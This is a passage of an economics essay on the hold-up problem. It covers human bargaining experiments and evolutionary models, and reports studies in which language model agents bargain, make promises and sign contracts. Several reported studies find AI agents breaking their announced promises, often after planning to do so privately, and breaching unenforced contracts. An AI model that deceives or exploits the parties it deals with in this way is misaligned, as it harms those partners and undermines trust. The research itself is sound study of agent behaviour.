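| Sellers' average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with a price range received about 10 more than sellers with a fixed price, but delivered low quality four times as often. With a price range, buyers had to pay around 75 to get the quality that a fixed price of 40 secured. Buyers learned this, and the share of fixed-price contracts rose from 38 per cent in the first round to 56 per cent in the last.

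Every seller dealt with both kinds of contract, so the difference does not come from resentful sellers choosing price ranges. Of the 68 sellers in the main treatment, 24 delivered low quality only under a price range and 27 never did. The other 17 delivered low quality at least once at a fixed price, contrary to the theory's prediction, although 7 of them did so only once and delivered low quality more often under price ranges.

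### Is a dislike of inequality enough?

Fehr and Schmidt's model clearly does not explain how often sellers delivered low quality in the Zurich experiment. At a fixed price of 40, the buyer earns 100 and the seller 20. Delivering low quality costs the seller 5 and the buyer 40, which narrows the gap by 35. In the model, the seller does this if 35α is greater than 5, or α is above one seventh. In Fehr and Schmidt's table, 70 per cent of people are above that value, but only 6 per cent of deliveries at a fixed price were of low quality. The model also predicts that sellers who receive more should deliver low quality no more often, but they did so more often. Reciprocity does no better. It predicts more low quality at a fixed price, because a buyer who offers one has made the less generous choice.

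It is less clear how much this tells us about Hoppe and Schmitz's investors. Fehr and colleagues also ran a treatment in which a random draw replaced the auction, using prices from earlier auctions. Sellers then shaded significantly more at fixed prices, although the prices were the same. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder conclude in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* that a contract becomes a reference point only if a competitive market has set its terms. Nobody competed for Hoppe and Schmitz's contracts, and the rules of the experiment set the price of €15. By that standard, their renegotiable option should have been a weak reference point.

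It can be defended on two grounds. First, the price in the Zurich experiment gave the buyer about five sixths of the gain, and perhaps only competition could make such a price acceptable. A price of €15, by contrast, gives each side €7 and may not need a market to justify it. Second, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in further experiments that contracts can remain reference points when people are free to revise them. Informal agreements reduced the problem of mismatched expectations but did not remove it.

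The fairness of the €15 price also allows a rival explanation. Without a contract, a fair-minded buyer may divide the gross surplus and pay €11. That leaves the investor with €3, less than the €5 they would have earned by not investing and splitting the value of the ordinary product. The option price divides the net surplus equally. Fair-minded buyers could learn from it what the investor needs, and investors could learn what fair-minded buyers are likely to pay. The option could therefore raise investment even if nobody feels entitled to anything. This explanation still relies on inequity aversion, but adds that people are unsure which division counts as equal. Alternatively, some buyers may have treated their signature as a promise to pay €15, although the contract expressly allowed them to decline. If the investor would otherwise accept €1, a selfish buyer would keep that promise only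 if breaking it bothered them at least as much as losing €14.

An option at a price other than €15 would help distinguish between these explanations. At €12, the investor would earn €4 and the buyer €10. If contracts set entitlements, prices after a renegotiable option should move towards €12, and investors should accept them. If the option only helps people find the equal division, a price of €12 would be a poor guide to it, and the renegotiable option should lose much of its advantage over no contract.

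## Language model agents in a hold-up experiment

Among people, the renegotiable option raised investment, contrary to theory. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same game as agents for imaginary companies. The renegotiable option did not affect how much the models invested.

The models were Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI. Either one model played the investor and the other the buyer, or GPT-6.1 Sol played both roles. The researchers told each agent which company it worked for, instructed it to maximise that company's profit, and gave it the full rules, including what each side would earn from every possible outcome. They also told it that the two sides would never deal with each other again.

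The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios, such as fitting a seawater treatment unit to one aquarium's tank walls. Half used Hoppe and Schmitz's numbers, in thousands of dollars instead of euros, and the other half used triple those amounts. Each of the three pairings played every scenario once under five arrangements, for a total of 1,440 games. Four arrangements came from the human experiment, and the fifth was a control with no contract, in which the rules included $15,000 as a commonly quoted but nonbinding price.

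| Arrangement | Human pairs with an investment | Agent pairs with an investment | What an agent pair earned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0 of 288 | $10,000 |
| No contract, with a quoted price | not tested | 0 of 288 | $10,000 |
| Fixed price | 23.4% | 0 of 288 | nothing |
| Option | 90.9% | 288 of 288 | $14,000 |
| Option with renegotiation | 67.2% | 0 of 288 | $10,000 |

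The last column is calculated from the outcomes using the original numbers. The agents did better than people under the plain option and worse under all the others. Under the fixed price, every investor signed and every buyer refused, so each pair lost even the $10,000 that an ordinary unit would have brought.

In the 864 games where buyers could name a price, they offered nothing or the smallest possible amount in all but two, and the investors accepted every offer. Before deciding, the investors estimated that adapting the unit would bring in at most about $300 more on average, compared with $15,000 under the plain option. One Claude investor with a renegotiable option wrote, "Whether or not I adapt, the buyer gains more by declining the option". It reasoned that it would accept an offer of about zero, so adapting would cost $8,000 and earn nothing. The buyer declined the option, offered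 $1,000 and got the unit.

These rates are less reliable than 288 games would suggest. The researchers played each combination once and varied mainly the business story, and the results were the same in every story, so the games are closer to repeats of the same few games than to independent observations. The p-values describe how the result varies across stories and give little evidence about other models or prompts.

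### What buyers would have paid

No investor adapted a unit when the buyer could set the price, so the games did not show how buyers would treat an investor who had adapted one. Yao and colleagues therefore tested buyers directly in 768 separate trials, some with an adapted unit and some without. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even for an adapted unit worth $22,000, and none used the renegotiable option.

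The investors were therefore right about the buyers they faced. A human investor who knew how these buyers behave would keep the money too. In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, though, an investor might reasonably hope to meet a buyer who felt bound to pay €15. So the buyers' behaviour alone could explain the gap between people and agents. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would invest if it expected a fair buyer.

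It also leaves out the investor's power to punish, which protected some human investors. The agents accepted offers of zero, but only for units they had not adapted, so there was no loss to retaliate for. The experiment did not test whether an agent that had spent $8,000 adapting a unit would accept $1,000 for it.

### Was it the instruction to maximise profit?

The simplest explanation is that the agents were following their instruction to maximise profit. To test this, Yao and colleagues ran 1,152 more games in which half of the agents received the same prompt without that instruction. In both halves, the researchers stopped asking investors to estimate their revenue before deciding, because the question might prompt a calculation.

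With or without the instruction, every investor adapted the unit under the plain option, and none did under the renegotiable option or without a contract. Buyers still offered at most $1,000 for an adapted unit at the original numbers. The only visible difference was that GPT-6.1 Sol, as the investor, declined to take part in 6 of 96 games without a contract.

This rules out the instruction as the sole cause, but the rest of the prompt was not neutral. The agent was still the "sales agent" or "procurement agent" of a company, and one of the two wordings still described the payoffs as profit. An employee in that position might feel obliged to get the best price without being told to. Hoppe and Schmitz's students played for themselves and could be generous with their own money. A fairer comparison would have the agents play on their own behalf, or for an owner who says they care about fairness.

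### Was it the textbook answer?

Hold-up is a standard topic in economics, so the agents might have recalled from their training text that options protect investment and that renegotiation undoes the protection. In the original game, the textbook answer is also the best choice, so the main results cannot show whether the agents recalled it or worked it out.

Yao and colleagues therefore changed the numbers so that the familiar answer became wrong. In one scenario, the investment costs $8,000 and raises the unit's value to the buyer from $14,000 to $42,000, and the option price is $10,000. The buyer will use the option even without the investment, so the investor earns $10,000 by not investing and $2,000 by investing. An agent that had only learned that options make investment worthwhile would still invest.

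None of the 48 investors in games of this kind invested. This was good for the investor's company, but the pair lost the $20,000 that the investment would have added. In other scenarios, the option price was high enough to deter the buyer from taking an ordinary unit but too low to repay the investor. Only nine of those games reached the investment decision, all with Claude as the investor, and it never invested. GPT-6.1 Sol refused to sign such contracts. Every investor invested when the option price was suitable.

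This is good evidence that the agents followed the stated payoffs under the plain option. The evidence is weaker for the renegotiable option, where no price makes investment worthwhile for a self-interested investor, so the researchers had no version in which investing was the self-interested choice.

A further experiment comes closer to a hold-up experiment. The agent played a buyer who could invest at one of four levels, and the seller was a simple pricing program. In one scenario, the levels cost $0, $15,000, $30,000 and $45,000 and made the deal worth $80,000, $145,000, $167,500 and $172,500. If the program named the price, it left the agent only $500, so the agent's best choice was to invest nothing. If the agent named the price, it paid $500 and kept the rest, so the third level was best, with a profit of $137,000. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the best level in all 768 decisions.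 So they invest when the rules let them keep the proceeds, at least against a program whose behaviour they can work out exactly.

Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, almost always invested nothing when the program set the price, but did badly when they set it themselves. On average, Haiku missed out on about $32,000 of an attainable $137,000 and Luna on about $89,000, mostly by offering the program far more than it needed. When the researchers told the models which prices the program would accept, the losses fell to about $5,000 for Haiku and $37,000 for Luna. The models might have seemed generous from their prices alone, but they had misjudged what the program would accept.

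### Or training?

That leaves what the models learned in training, which Yao and colleagues did not vary. Older comparisons suggest that it may matter whether a model was trained to work through problems at length before answering, as reasoning models are. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with its predecessor GPT-4o in games where each player can contribute to a common pool. Groups of GPT-4o earned more than groups of o1, but in mixed groups o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reported the same contrast, with almost no free-riding among traditional models.

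Solving a game from its last move requires this kind of reasoning, so it is plausible that better reasoning brings more hold-up. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in other ways too, and both are now old. The reasoning versions of the DeepSeek and Claude models punished more in the ultimatum game but less in another game. If reasoning models are more likely to refuse bad offers, that would protect investors.

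Trust also depends on what a model has learned to expect of people. *Social Priors* (2026) studied how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust, comparing prosocial and antisocial versions of models in a trust game. The prosocial versions expected more money back from strangers. After the other player had reciprocated ten times, the antisocial versions sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to someone described as a user of AI assistants, while the prosocial versions sent about $8.60 to both. When a random device decided the returns, with the same record of payments, the two versions sent almost the same amounts ($8.90 and $9.00), so the difference was mostly about people rather than willingness to take risks. One would expect the antisocial versions to invest less in a hold-up game.

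### Ultimatum offers from other models

Many language models don't make tiny offers in a plain ultimatum game, which suggests they aren't simply selfish. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000, without telling them to maximise anything. The prompts varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. Araujo and Uhlig repeated each combination 50 times.

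| Model | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% |

The same model's offers could vary widely between conditions, which the averages do not show. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 per cent when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Four of the six models offered more when the responder was a person, but Gemma offered much less.

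Araujo and Uhlig first suggested that training models to be helpful had made some of them too polite. In a later abstract, they instead attribute the very generous offers to the models' fear of rejection, which they find puzzling. If so, these offers are more like the overpayments by Yao and colleagues' smaller models than like offers made from a taste for equality. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

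Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave ten larger models the instructions that villagers in north-east India had received in an ultimatum experiment. They asked each model 150 times in every condition. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered larger shares than the villagers, while DeepSeek-R1 most often offered a single rupee. Five of the ten models, including Sonnet, gave more when the other player could not reject the offer than when rejection was possible. Most people would do the reverse, as would someone who gives out of fear of rejection.

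The offers also depended on the wording of the prompt. Most models offered more when one added sentence asked them to respond as a human would, but GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Nearly every model offered less when told that it already had money, although this information made little difference to the villagers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was more generous than people in an ultimatum game, but its GPT-6.1 Sol offered next to nothing for an adapted unit. The newer model may be more calculating, or the company role may have led to less generous offers. These two experiments can't show which, because both the model and the prompt changed. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on the villagers' instructions would help to settle it.

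*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which models in the responder's role also rejected low offers as people do, unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers. Instructions had a much stronger effect in these studies than Yao and colleagues found. But Yao and colleagues' investors never faced a low offer after sinking money, and a model that rejects an offer of $1 gives up nothing, since nobody pays it.

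Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated models' preferences with 15 standard tasks and then had the same models play three games in which private and common interests conflict. The preferences from the tasks did not consistently predict play in the games, which gives reason to doubt that a model's taste for fairness in a simple task would predict how it treats an investor. Estimates from one game did help to predict play in the others, so behaviour in a hold-up game may be a better guide to behaviour in similar bargains than any ultimatum offer.

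### Do agents keep their word?

Some human buyers may have felt bound by the option price, but the buyers in the replay apparently did not. Experiments with explicit announcements suggest that this is common.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a game, told each what it had publicly announced it would do, and asked what it would actually do. The prompt told the models to maximise their payout. On average they departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases. The rate was 56.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest rate, at 29.4 per cent.

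The figure overstates how often the models cheated anyone. The researchers had chosen the announcements, so a model that departed from one was not breaking its own promise. Many departures also did no harm. Models took a gain 72.9 per cent of the time when it did not hurt the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when it did. This distinction is of limited use for hold-up, however. If a buyer promises $15,000 for an adapted unit and pays $1,000, the pair's total earnings are unchanged, so a measure based on the total would show no harm to the group, although the investor has lost $14,000.

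In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of six games, and each agent wrote a private plan, made its announcement and then acted. How often agents broke their word depended mostly on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never did so in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9 per cent of the time in a game where one player has to bear a cost for the rest. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 per cent of its announcements in the lowest-effort game and 96.7 per cent in a game where five diners split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish.

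Keeping one's word is in a player's interest in the minimum-effort game if the others keep theirs, but not in the shared-bill game. The Nash demand game and the ultimatum game differ in the same way. In the cases with the most deception, the agents had already planned privately to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke.

Repetition changed some models' behaviour. In the bill-splitting game, every Claude agent broke its word in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second, after seeing how the others had acted. Yao and colleagues studied one-off deals, which resemble the first round. A high rate of broken announcements does not always mean exploitation, however. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements in this game by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off.

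Contracts give a closer parallel. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), language model agents acting as a customer and a catering supplier negotiated an agreement in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks while prices changed and deliveries went missing. Nothing enforced the agreement, and agents breached it against cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, even when it was easy to satisfy. Instructing the agents not to breach, or describing institutions that made breaching unattractive, lowered the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent but considerably reduced the agents' own earnings.

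Together with the replay, this suggests that adding an instruction to the prompt affects behaviour more than removing one. Deleting the order to maximise profit did not make buyers bargain less hard, but telling agents to honour the contract made most of them do so. Nobody has yet tried this second instruction in Hoppe and Schmitz's game. A buyer told to respect the option price would presumably pay it. Whether investors would then invest depends on what they know about the buyer's instructions, since each agent in the replay saw only its partner's moves, not its prompt.

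### Famous games and absent people

The ultimatum game was first published more than forty years ago, and it appears many times in any large model's training data. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, like people, rejected more offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, and suggested that the models may be reproducing well-known results. A model that makes a fair offer may likewise be reproducing text about fair offers. The replay changed the numbers, which protects it from this problem better than most studies, but only for the contracts where the new numbers could reverse the answer.

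A second weakness is that the agents dealt only with each other or with a program, never with a person. Yao and colleagues took their human rates from a separate experiment with its own participants, stakes and screens. People seem to judge an agent's offer by the same standard as a person's. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an equal split the most appropriate offer whether a person or a language model made it. A human investor who expected an equal split from a buyer's agent and was offered $1,000 might well refuse, as investors in the Arizona and Virginia experiments often did, and the agent's company would lose the whole deal.

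The investor's agent might also get worse terms because it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could agree on a split. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round (£0.73 against £0.88), mainly because they received smaller shares in the deals they joined. The penalty was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. Human buyers who treated an investor's agent this way would pay it less, and the investor's margin in a hold-up game is already small. In Hoppe and Schmitz's game, a price 18 per cent below €15 would leave the investor €4.30 after costs, less than the €5 from selling the ordinary product to a fair-minded buyer.

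## Which dispositions protect investment, and whether artificial agents need them

In Yao and colleagues' replay, the buyers' agents would have paid almost nothing for an adapted unit, so the investors' agents kept their money. Many people behave differently because they have dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way even when acting otherwise would pay more at the time. Developers and owners could try to give an artificial agent such a disposition, but they would need to know which ones protect an investment and what each costs the agent that has it.

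### Five dispositions in the 60/100 game

Suppose one player in the 60/100 game has a disposition, and the other player knows this and cares only about money.

A proposer who dislikes unfair gain strongly enough, with β above one half in Fehr and Schmidt's model, offers 80 even if the investor would accept less. Ellingsen and Johannesson prove that if the investor knows this, the only subgame perfect outcome is an investment followed by an 80:20 split. The proposer gives up 79 kronor by offering 80 instead of 1, but a proposer whom everyone knows to be selfish gets no investment and earns nothing.

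A proposer who keeps promises can do better than that, because promising 61 kronor is enough to persuade a selfish investor and leaves the proposer with 39 instead of 20. If the proposer is otherwise selfish, breaking the promise has to feel as bad as losing 60 kronor. The players also need a way to communicate, because the disposition has no effect until the proposer makes a promise.

A dislike of getting less than the proposer cannot sustain investment, because it never leads an investor to refuse 50, and the investor needs 60 to break even. Only a firmer commitment would work, such as a rule of refusing anything below 80. If the proposer believes the investor will follow the rule, it costs the investor nothing, because the proposer never offers less than 80. If the proposer offers 50 anyway, the investor loses 60 by refusing, compared with 10 by accepting.

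A proposer who repays kindness can also sustain investment, but the investor's kindness shrinks as the expected repayment grows. Someone who invests 60 and expects 80 back is leaving the proposer only 20. The formula that Dufwenberg and colleagues used for vengeance shows how this works if one extends it to kindness. An investor who expects x gives the proposer 100 − x by investing and nothing by staying out, so the investor's kindness is half of 100 − x. Each krona that the proposer hands over costs 1 and brings ρ(100 − x)/2 in satisfaction, where ρ measures how much the proposer cares about repaying. Offers settle where the two are equal:

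x = 100 − 2/ρ.

The proposer offers 60 when ρ is 0.05 and 80 when ρ is 0.1. Below 0.05, the proposer is not grateful enough to make an offer that covers the investor's cost.

| Disposition, if a selfish partner knows of it | Investor earns | Proposer earns | Most the holder gives up by acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer dislikes unfair gain (β above 0.5) | 20 | 20 | 79 |
| Proposer keeps a promise of 61 | 1 | 39 | 60 |
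| Investor dislikes being behind | 0 | 0 | less than 50 |
| Investor refuses anything below 80 | 20 | 20 | 79 |
| Proposer repays kindness (ρ = 0.1) | 20 | 20 | 79 |

### The price of doubt

These figures assume that the other player is certain whether a promise is reliable. Suppose the investor thinks it is reliable with probability p, and that unreliable proposers make the same promise but then pay almost nothing. The promise must then be worth at least 60/p to attract an investment, so a reliable proposer can keep at most 100 − 60/p. That is about 33 kronor if the investor trusts nine proposers in ten, 20 if three in four, and nothing if three in five. Reliable proposers therefore earn less because investors cannot tell them apart from unreliable ones.

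Doubt about a threat has a similar effect. A selfish proposer will meet a demand for 80 rather than offer 1 only if they think the investor is at least about 80% likely to reject the low offer. For a demand of 61, the threshold is about 60%. Investors whose resolve is real but can't be seen may have to prove it by rejecting low offers, which can leave them up to 60 kronor worse off than if they had not invested.

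The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions solve this problem. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) gives the example of blushing, which embarrasses a liar at the time but gives a person known to blush a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank developed the idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises the book's argument that guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain from it, and that anger makes them punish cheats even when doing so is not in their interest.

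Guilt fits the proposer who keeps a promise, and anger fits the investor who refuses. Both emotions need a visible sign that people who don't feel them cannot easily fake. The Stockholm investors saw only a written note, so they could not see a proposer blush, and seven of the 17 who received a promise did not invest.

### Where the dispositions could come from

If such dispositions cost their holders money, one has to explain why anyone has them. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed studying this by assuming that people choose rationally given their preferences, but that preferences which bring in more resources spread through the population. In their model, players could recognise each other's preferences, so proposers made fair offers to anyone who would refuse an unfair one, and these offers made up for any money lost through a taste for revenge.

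*The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) drops the assumption that proposers can recognize vengeful responders, because every responder would like to pass for one. In the model, proposers divide 2 units and can offer either an equal split or a tiny amount ε. Selfish responders accept either offer, while vengeful responders refuse ε. Everyone in a group of N plays everyone else twice, once in each role, and knows only how many people of each type are in the group.

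Suppose that all proposers make the tiny offer. A vengeful player refuses N − 1 of them and so loses ε(N − 1). But as a proposer, the vengeful player meets one more accepting responder than a selfish player does, because a selfish player is one of the accepting responders and cannot meet themselves. That is worth 2 − ε. The vengeful player therefore earns more if

2 − ε > ε(N − 1), which means N < 2/ε.

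Refusing an unfair offer hurts the proposer far more than the refuser, and in a small group that is enough to put the refuser ahead. Once enough players are vengeful, proposers switch to the equal split, out of fear rather than generosity. With 100 kronor to divide, vengeance spreads in groups of up to 99 people if the unfair offer is 1 krona, but only in groups of up to nine if it is 10 kronor.

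By the same arithmetic, this cannot protect the investor in the 60/100 game, because for an offer of 50 the group would need fewer than two members. Evolution of this kind can explain why people refuse insulting offers, but not why anyone would refuse 50 in order to get 80.

A disposition to take sunk costs into account would be more useful. Carmichael and MacLeod (2003), in *Caring About Sunk Costs*, argue that it can help people invest efficiently in a simple model of team production. Economists teach students to ignore sunk costs, so this would mean that an apparent mistake can be useful. *Crying Over Spilt Milk* shows that, under some conditions, a norm can evolve in which people first recover their investments and then divide the rest equally. In the 60/100 game, that norm gives the investor 80.

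In a less encouraging model, Ellingsen and Robles (2000, *Does Evolution Solve the Hold-up Problem?*) studied players who care only about money. The players mostly stick to what they are doing, sometimes switch to what would pay best, and occasionally make a random change. If the partner makes an ultimatum offer, evolution does not select any particular level of investment, and both no investment and efficient investment can last.

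One reason is that when the threat of refusal keeps offers fair, nobody finds out which investors would carry it out. Suppose everyone invests and every proposer offers 80 for fear of a refusal. Investors who would accept 1 krona earn just as much as those who would refuse it, so they can become common without anyone noticing. Then a proposer offers 1, the investor accepts, and other proposers copy the offer. Huck and Oechssler found the same weakness when they let evolution act on fixed strategies instead of preferences, and in that version the unfair offer almost always took over.

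Hold-up is harder to escape in models where both sides invest. Dawid and MacLeod, in *Hold-up and the evolution of investment and bargaining norms*, find that efficient norms do not generally evolve, and suggest that this may help explain why people need institutions such as firms. In *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining*, Robles (2023) lets players whose bargaining fails look for a new partner, but they have to invest again. Those with the most expensive investments are the least willing to risk a breakdown, so they end up with a smaller share of the gross surplus. In Hackett's experiments, larger investors received larger shares. A failed bargain did not force his players to invest again, so the experiments do not refute the model, but they suggest that people bring norms to the laboratory that this kind of evolution would not produce.

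### Giving the disposition to a delegate

People who can appoint someone else to bargain for them do not have to rely on evolved dispositions. Yang tested this with 168 students in Tilburg, using the 60/100 game at small stakes. The investor could keep €6 or give it up to create €10, and the proposer then made an offer. In one version, a third player decided for the investor whether to accept. In another, a third player made the offer for the proposer.

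Before the investment decision, the player with the delegate filled in a form that set the delegate's pay, from €0 to €10, for every possible result. All three players saw the form, nobody could change it afterwards, and the money came from a separate budget. An investor could therefore pay the delegate more for refusing a bad offer than for accepting it, and a proposer could pay the delegate most for offering exactly €6. In theory, selfish players will write such contracts and investment will follow.

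| | No delegate | Investor has a delegate | Proposer has a delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors who invested | 45% | 49% | 46% |
| Offers below €6 | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| Average offer | €4.82 | €4.24 | €6.03 |
| Offers accepted | 90% | 75% | 97% |
| Investor's average earnings after investing | €4.50 | €3.48 | €5.95 |

Delegation did not raise investment overall. Proposers with a delegate made much less greedy offers, but investors still earned €5.95 by investing and €6 by not investing, so they had no reason to invest more. Investors with a delegate earned less from investing than those who decided for themselves. Their delegates turned down a quarter of all offers, including some good ones.

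Investors who had the delegate wrote the predicted contract in 38 per cent of cases, and invested in 77 per cent of those. Proposers who had the delegate wrote it in 44 per cent of cases, and investors invested in 53 per cent of those. The 77 per cent is hard to interpret, because the same person wrote the contract and decided whether to invest, and those who had already decided not to invest may not have bothered with the contract. The 53 per cent is more informative, since the investor was responding to someone else's contract, but it is not far above the 45 per cent without delegates. A contract that rewards an offer of exactly €6 only lets the investor break even. In the 5 per cent of cases where the proposer's contract favoured higher offers, 81 per cent of investors invested.

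About a third of the proposers' contracts paid the delegate for taking more than €4, and only 25 per cent of investors went ahead after seeing one of those. Showing the contract therefore helps proposers who have chosen good incentives and hurts those who have not, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Yang notes that the result matches Ellingsen and Johannesson's, since the proposer's contract works like a promise and the investor's like a threat.

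### Wanting something else, or reasoning differently

A fair-minded proposer offers 80 because, at the time of choosing, they prefer an 80:20 split to any other outcome. Backward induction still predicts their choice if it uses the right preferences. Like fairness, the aversion to breaking one's word that Ellingsen and Johannesson describe changes what a player wants but not how they reason.

One can also imagine a player who wants only money but carries out a plan because it was the best plan to have, even when abandoning it would now pay more. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example of the difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and the only other driver around is a stranger. The man promises a reward for a lift, to be paid when he gets home. His blush or voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does what will be worse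 for himself. He knows that he won't pay once he is home, and the stranger can see this, so he stays in the desert. Philosophers now call the problem Parfit's hitchhiker.

Suppose the lift costs the stranger 60 and is worth 100 to the man, who promises to pay 80. This is the 60/100 game with a proposer whose intentions are visible.

| The stranded man | If the stranger can read him | If the stranger cannot, but gives him a lift |
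|---|---|---|
| Wants only money, and decides afresh at home | Would not pay, so gets no lift | Does not pay |
| Minds breaking his word enough | Pays | Pays |
| Wants only money, and follows the policy that earns him the most | Pays | Does not pay |

A man who minds breaking his word gets the lift without any unusual theory of rational choice. If he gets it by following the best policy instead, he has to hand over 80 when, by his own standards, keeping the money would be better. Some decision theorists think paying is rational, and others think this view confuses having a useful disposition with choosing well. Functional decision theory, which AI safety researchers developed, recommends paying.

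The experiments mostly belong in the last column, because the players were anonymous and could not read each other. The Stockholm proposers kept their promises under these conditions, and some offered 80 without having promised anything. Concern for fairness or for keeping their word would explain this without assuming that they were following a policy. People who simply honoured past plans should also have carried out their threats, but four of the five investors who received less than they had demanded did not. So the human results are evidence about what people want, and do not by themselves favour an agent that sticks to plans it no longer has a reason to follow.

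*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory relies on David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization", which critics have devastated. On this idea, a rational person can stick to a cooperative plan even when departing from it would leave them better off. The article concludes that emotions can still commit people in assurance games, where cooperating is each player's best choice if the other cooperates. Keeping a promise made before a Nash demand game fits this description, but keeping one made before an ultimatum game does not. Frank's theory can also be read as saying that guilt makes a person prefer to pay, and on that reading it does not need Gauthier's idea.

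The two columns may differ less for artificial agents. A company that has dealt with a thousand copies of a model in effect knows how the next one will behave, so one copy's choice is close to a choice of policy for all of them. That would give even a purely profit-seeking agent a reason to pay, if it takes the other copies into account.

### Promise-keeping agents or better contracts

A buyer's agent that keeps its promises could help its owner in the game that Yao and colleagues used. Without a contract, the buyer gets an ordinary unit for almost nothing and earns $10,000. An adapted unit is worth $22,000 to the buyer and costs the investor $8,000 to adapt. If the investor believed the buyer's promise to pay $10,000 for an adapted unit, both companies would be $2,000 better off. Any price between $8,000 and $12,000 would benefit both.

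A preference for equal earnings would be more expensive. A fair-minded buyer earns $7,000 from an adapted unit or $5,000 from an ordinary one, while a selfish buyer earns $10,000. So a company has a selfish reason to want an agent that keeps its word but, in this game, no selfish reason to want one that shares equally.

The case for refusing unfair terms is strongest where there is already a contract. If the investor's agent would never sell for less than the price in a renegotiable option, and the buyer knew it, the buyer would do best to pay the $15,000 and earn $7,000. The contract also sets the price in advance, so the agent does not need its own view of what is fair. The danger is that the agent may still receive low offers. In Yang's experiment, 42 per cent of offers were below cost even when the contract rewarded the investor's delegate for refusing such offers.

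The opposing view is that enforceable contracts make these dispositions unnecessary. Under the plain option, all 288 pairs of agents invested even though every agent was seeking profit, and no agent had to judge the other's character. Where contracts leave gaps, reputation can fill some of them. In Haruvy and colleagues' experiment, buyers paid fair prices more often when suppliers could see the buyers' records, and companies that use agents usually deal repeatedly.

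Promise-keeping agents would also have to survive competition. Sajja and Zimmermann's agents breached fewer contracts when told to honour them, but earned considerably less. If owners replace the agents that earn least, they apply the same kind of selection as the evolutionary models, so honest agents would last only if their partners could recognise and reward them. That is difficult at present because partners usually see an agent's moves and messages but not its instructions, and models often do not do what they announced.

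Contracts and dispositions may also support each other. In Adriani and Sonderegger's (2013) model, people expect others to be like themselves, so trustworthy people are more optimistic and trade more. The extra trade can make up for what they lose by being trustworthy, and better institutions can help trustworthiness spread. Fehr and List's results suggest the opposite, since partners returned less money when an investor threatened to fine them. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger among artificial agents.

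An agent's firmness may also fail to protect an investment if its owner can overrule it. Once a company has invested $8,000, it would rather accept a buyer's offer of $1,000 than get nothing, so it may tell its agent to accept. A buyer who expects this can ignore the agent's firmness. Yang avoided the problem by making the forms unchangeable. A company could try to make its agent's disposition unchangeable too, but it would then be unable to correct the agent if the disposition turned out to be a mistake.

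### How a fixed disposition can go wrong

Others can exploit a disposition that they understand. Suppose a proposer divides 100 by repaying the investor's cost and splitting the rest equally. An investor who spent 60 should receive 80, but if the proposer cannot check the cost, the investor can claim to have spent 80 and receive 90. An agent that always keeps its promises has to be careful about making them, because other agents will ask for them. Ismayilov and Potters found that nearly all partners promised when investors asked them to. If a buyer's agent promises $15,000 for a unit that later proves to be worth $5,000, keeping the promise costs its company $10,000.

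Firmness can also become extortion. In Yang's theoretical solution, the investor pays the delegate to accept only the whole €10, rather than just enough to recover the €6. If both sides could commit this way, each would insist on everything and they would never agree.

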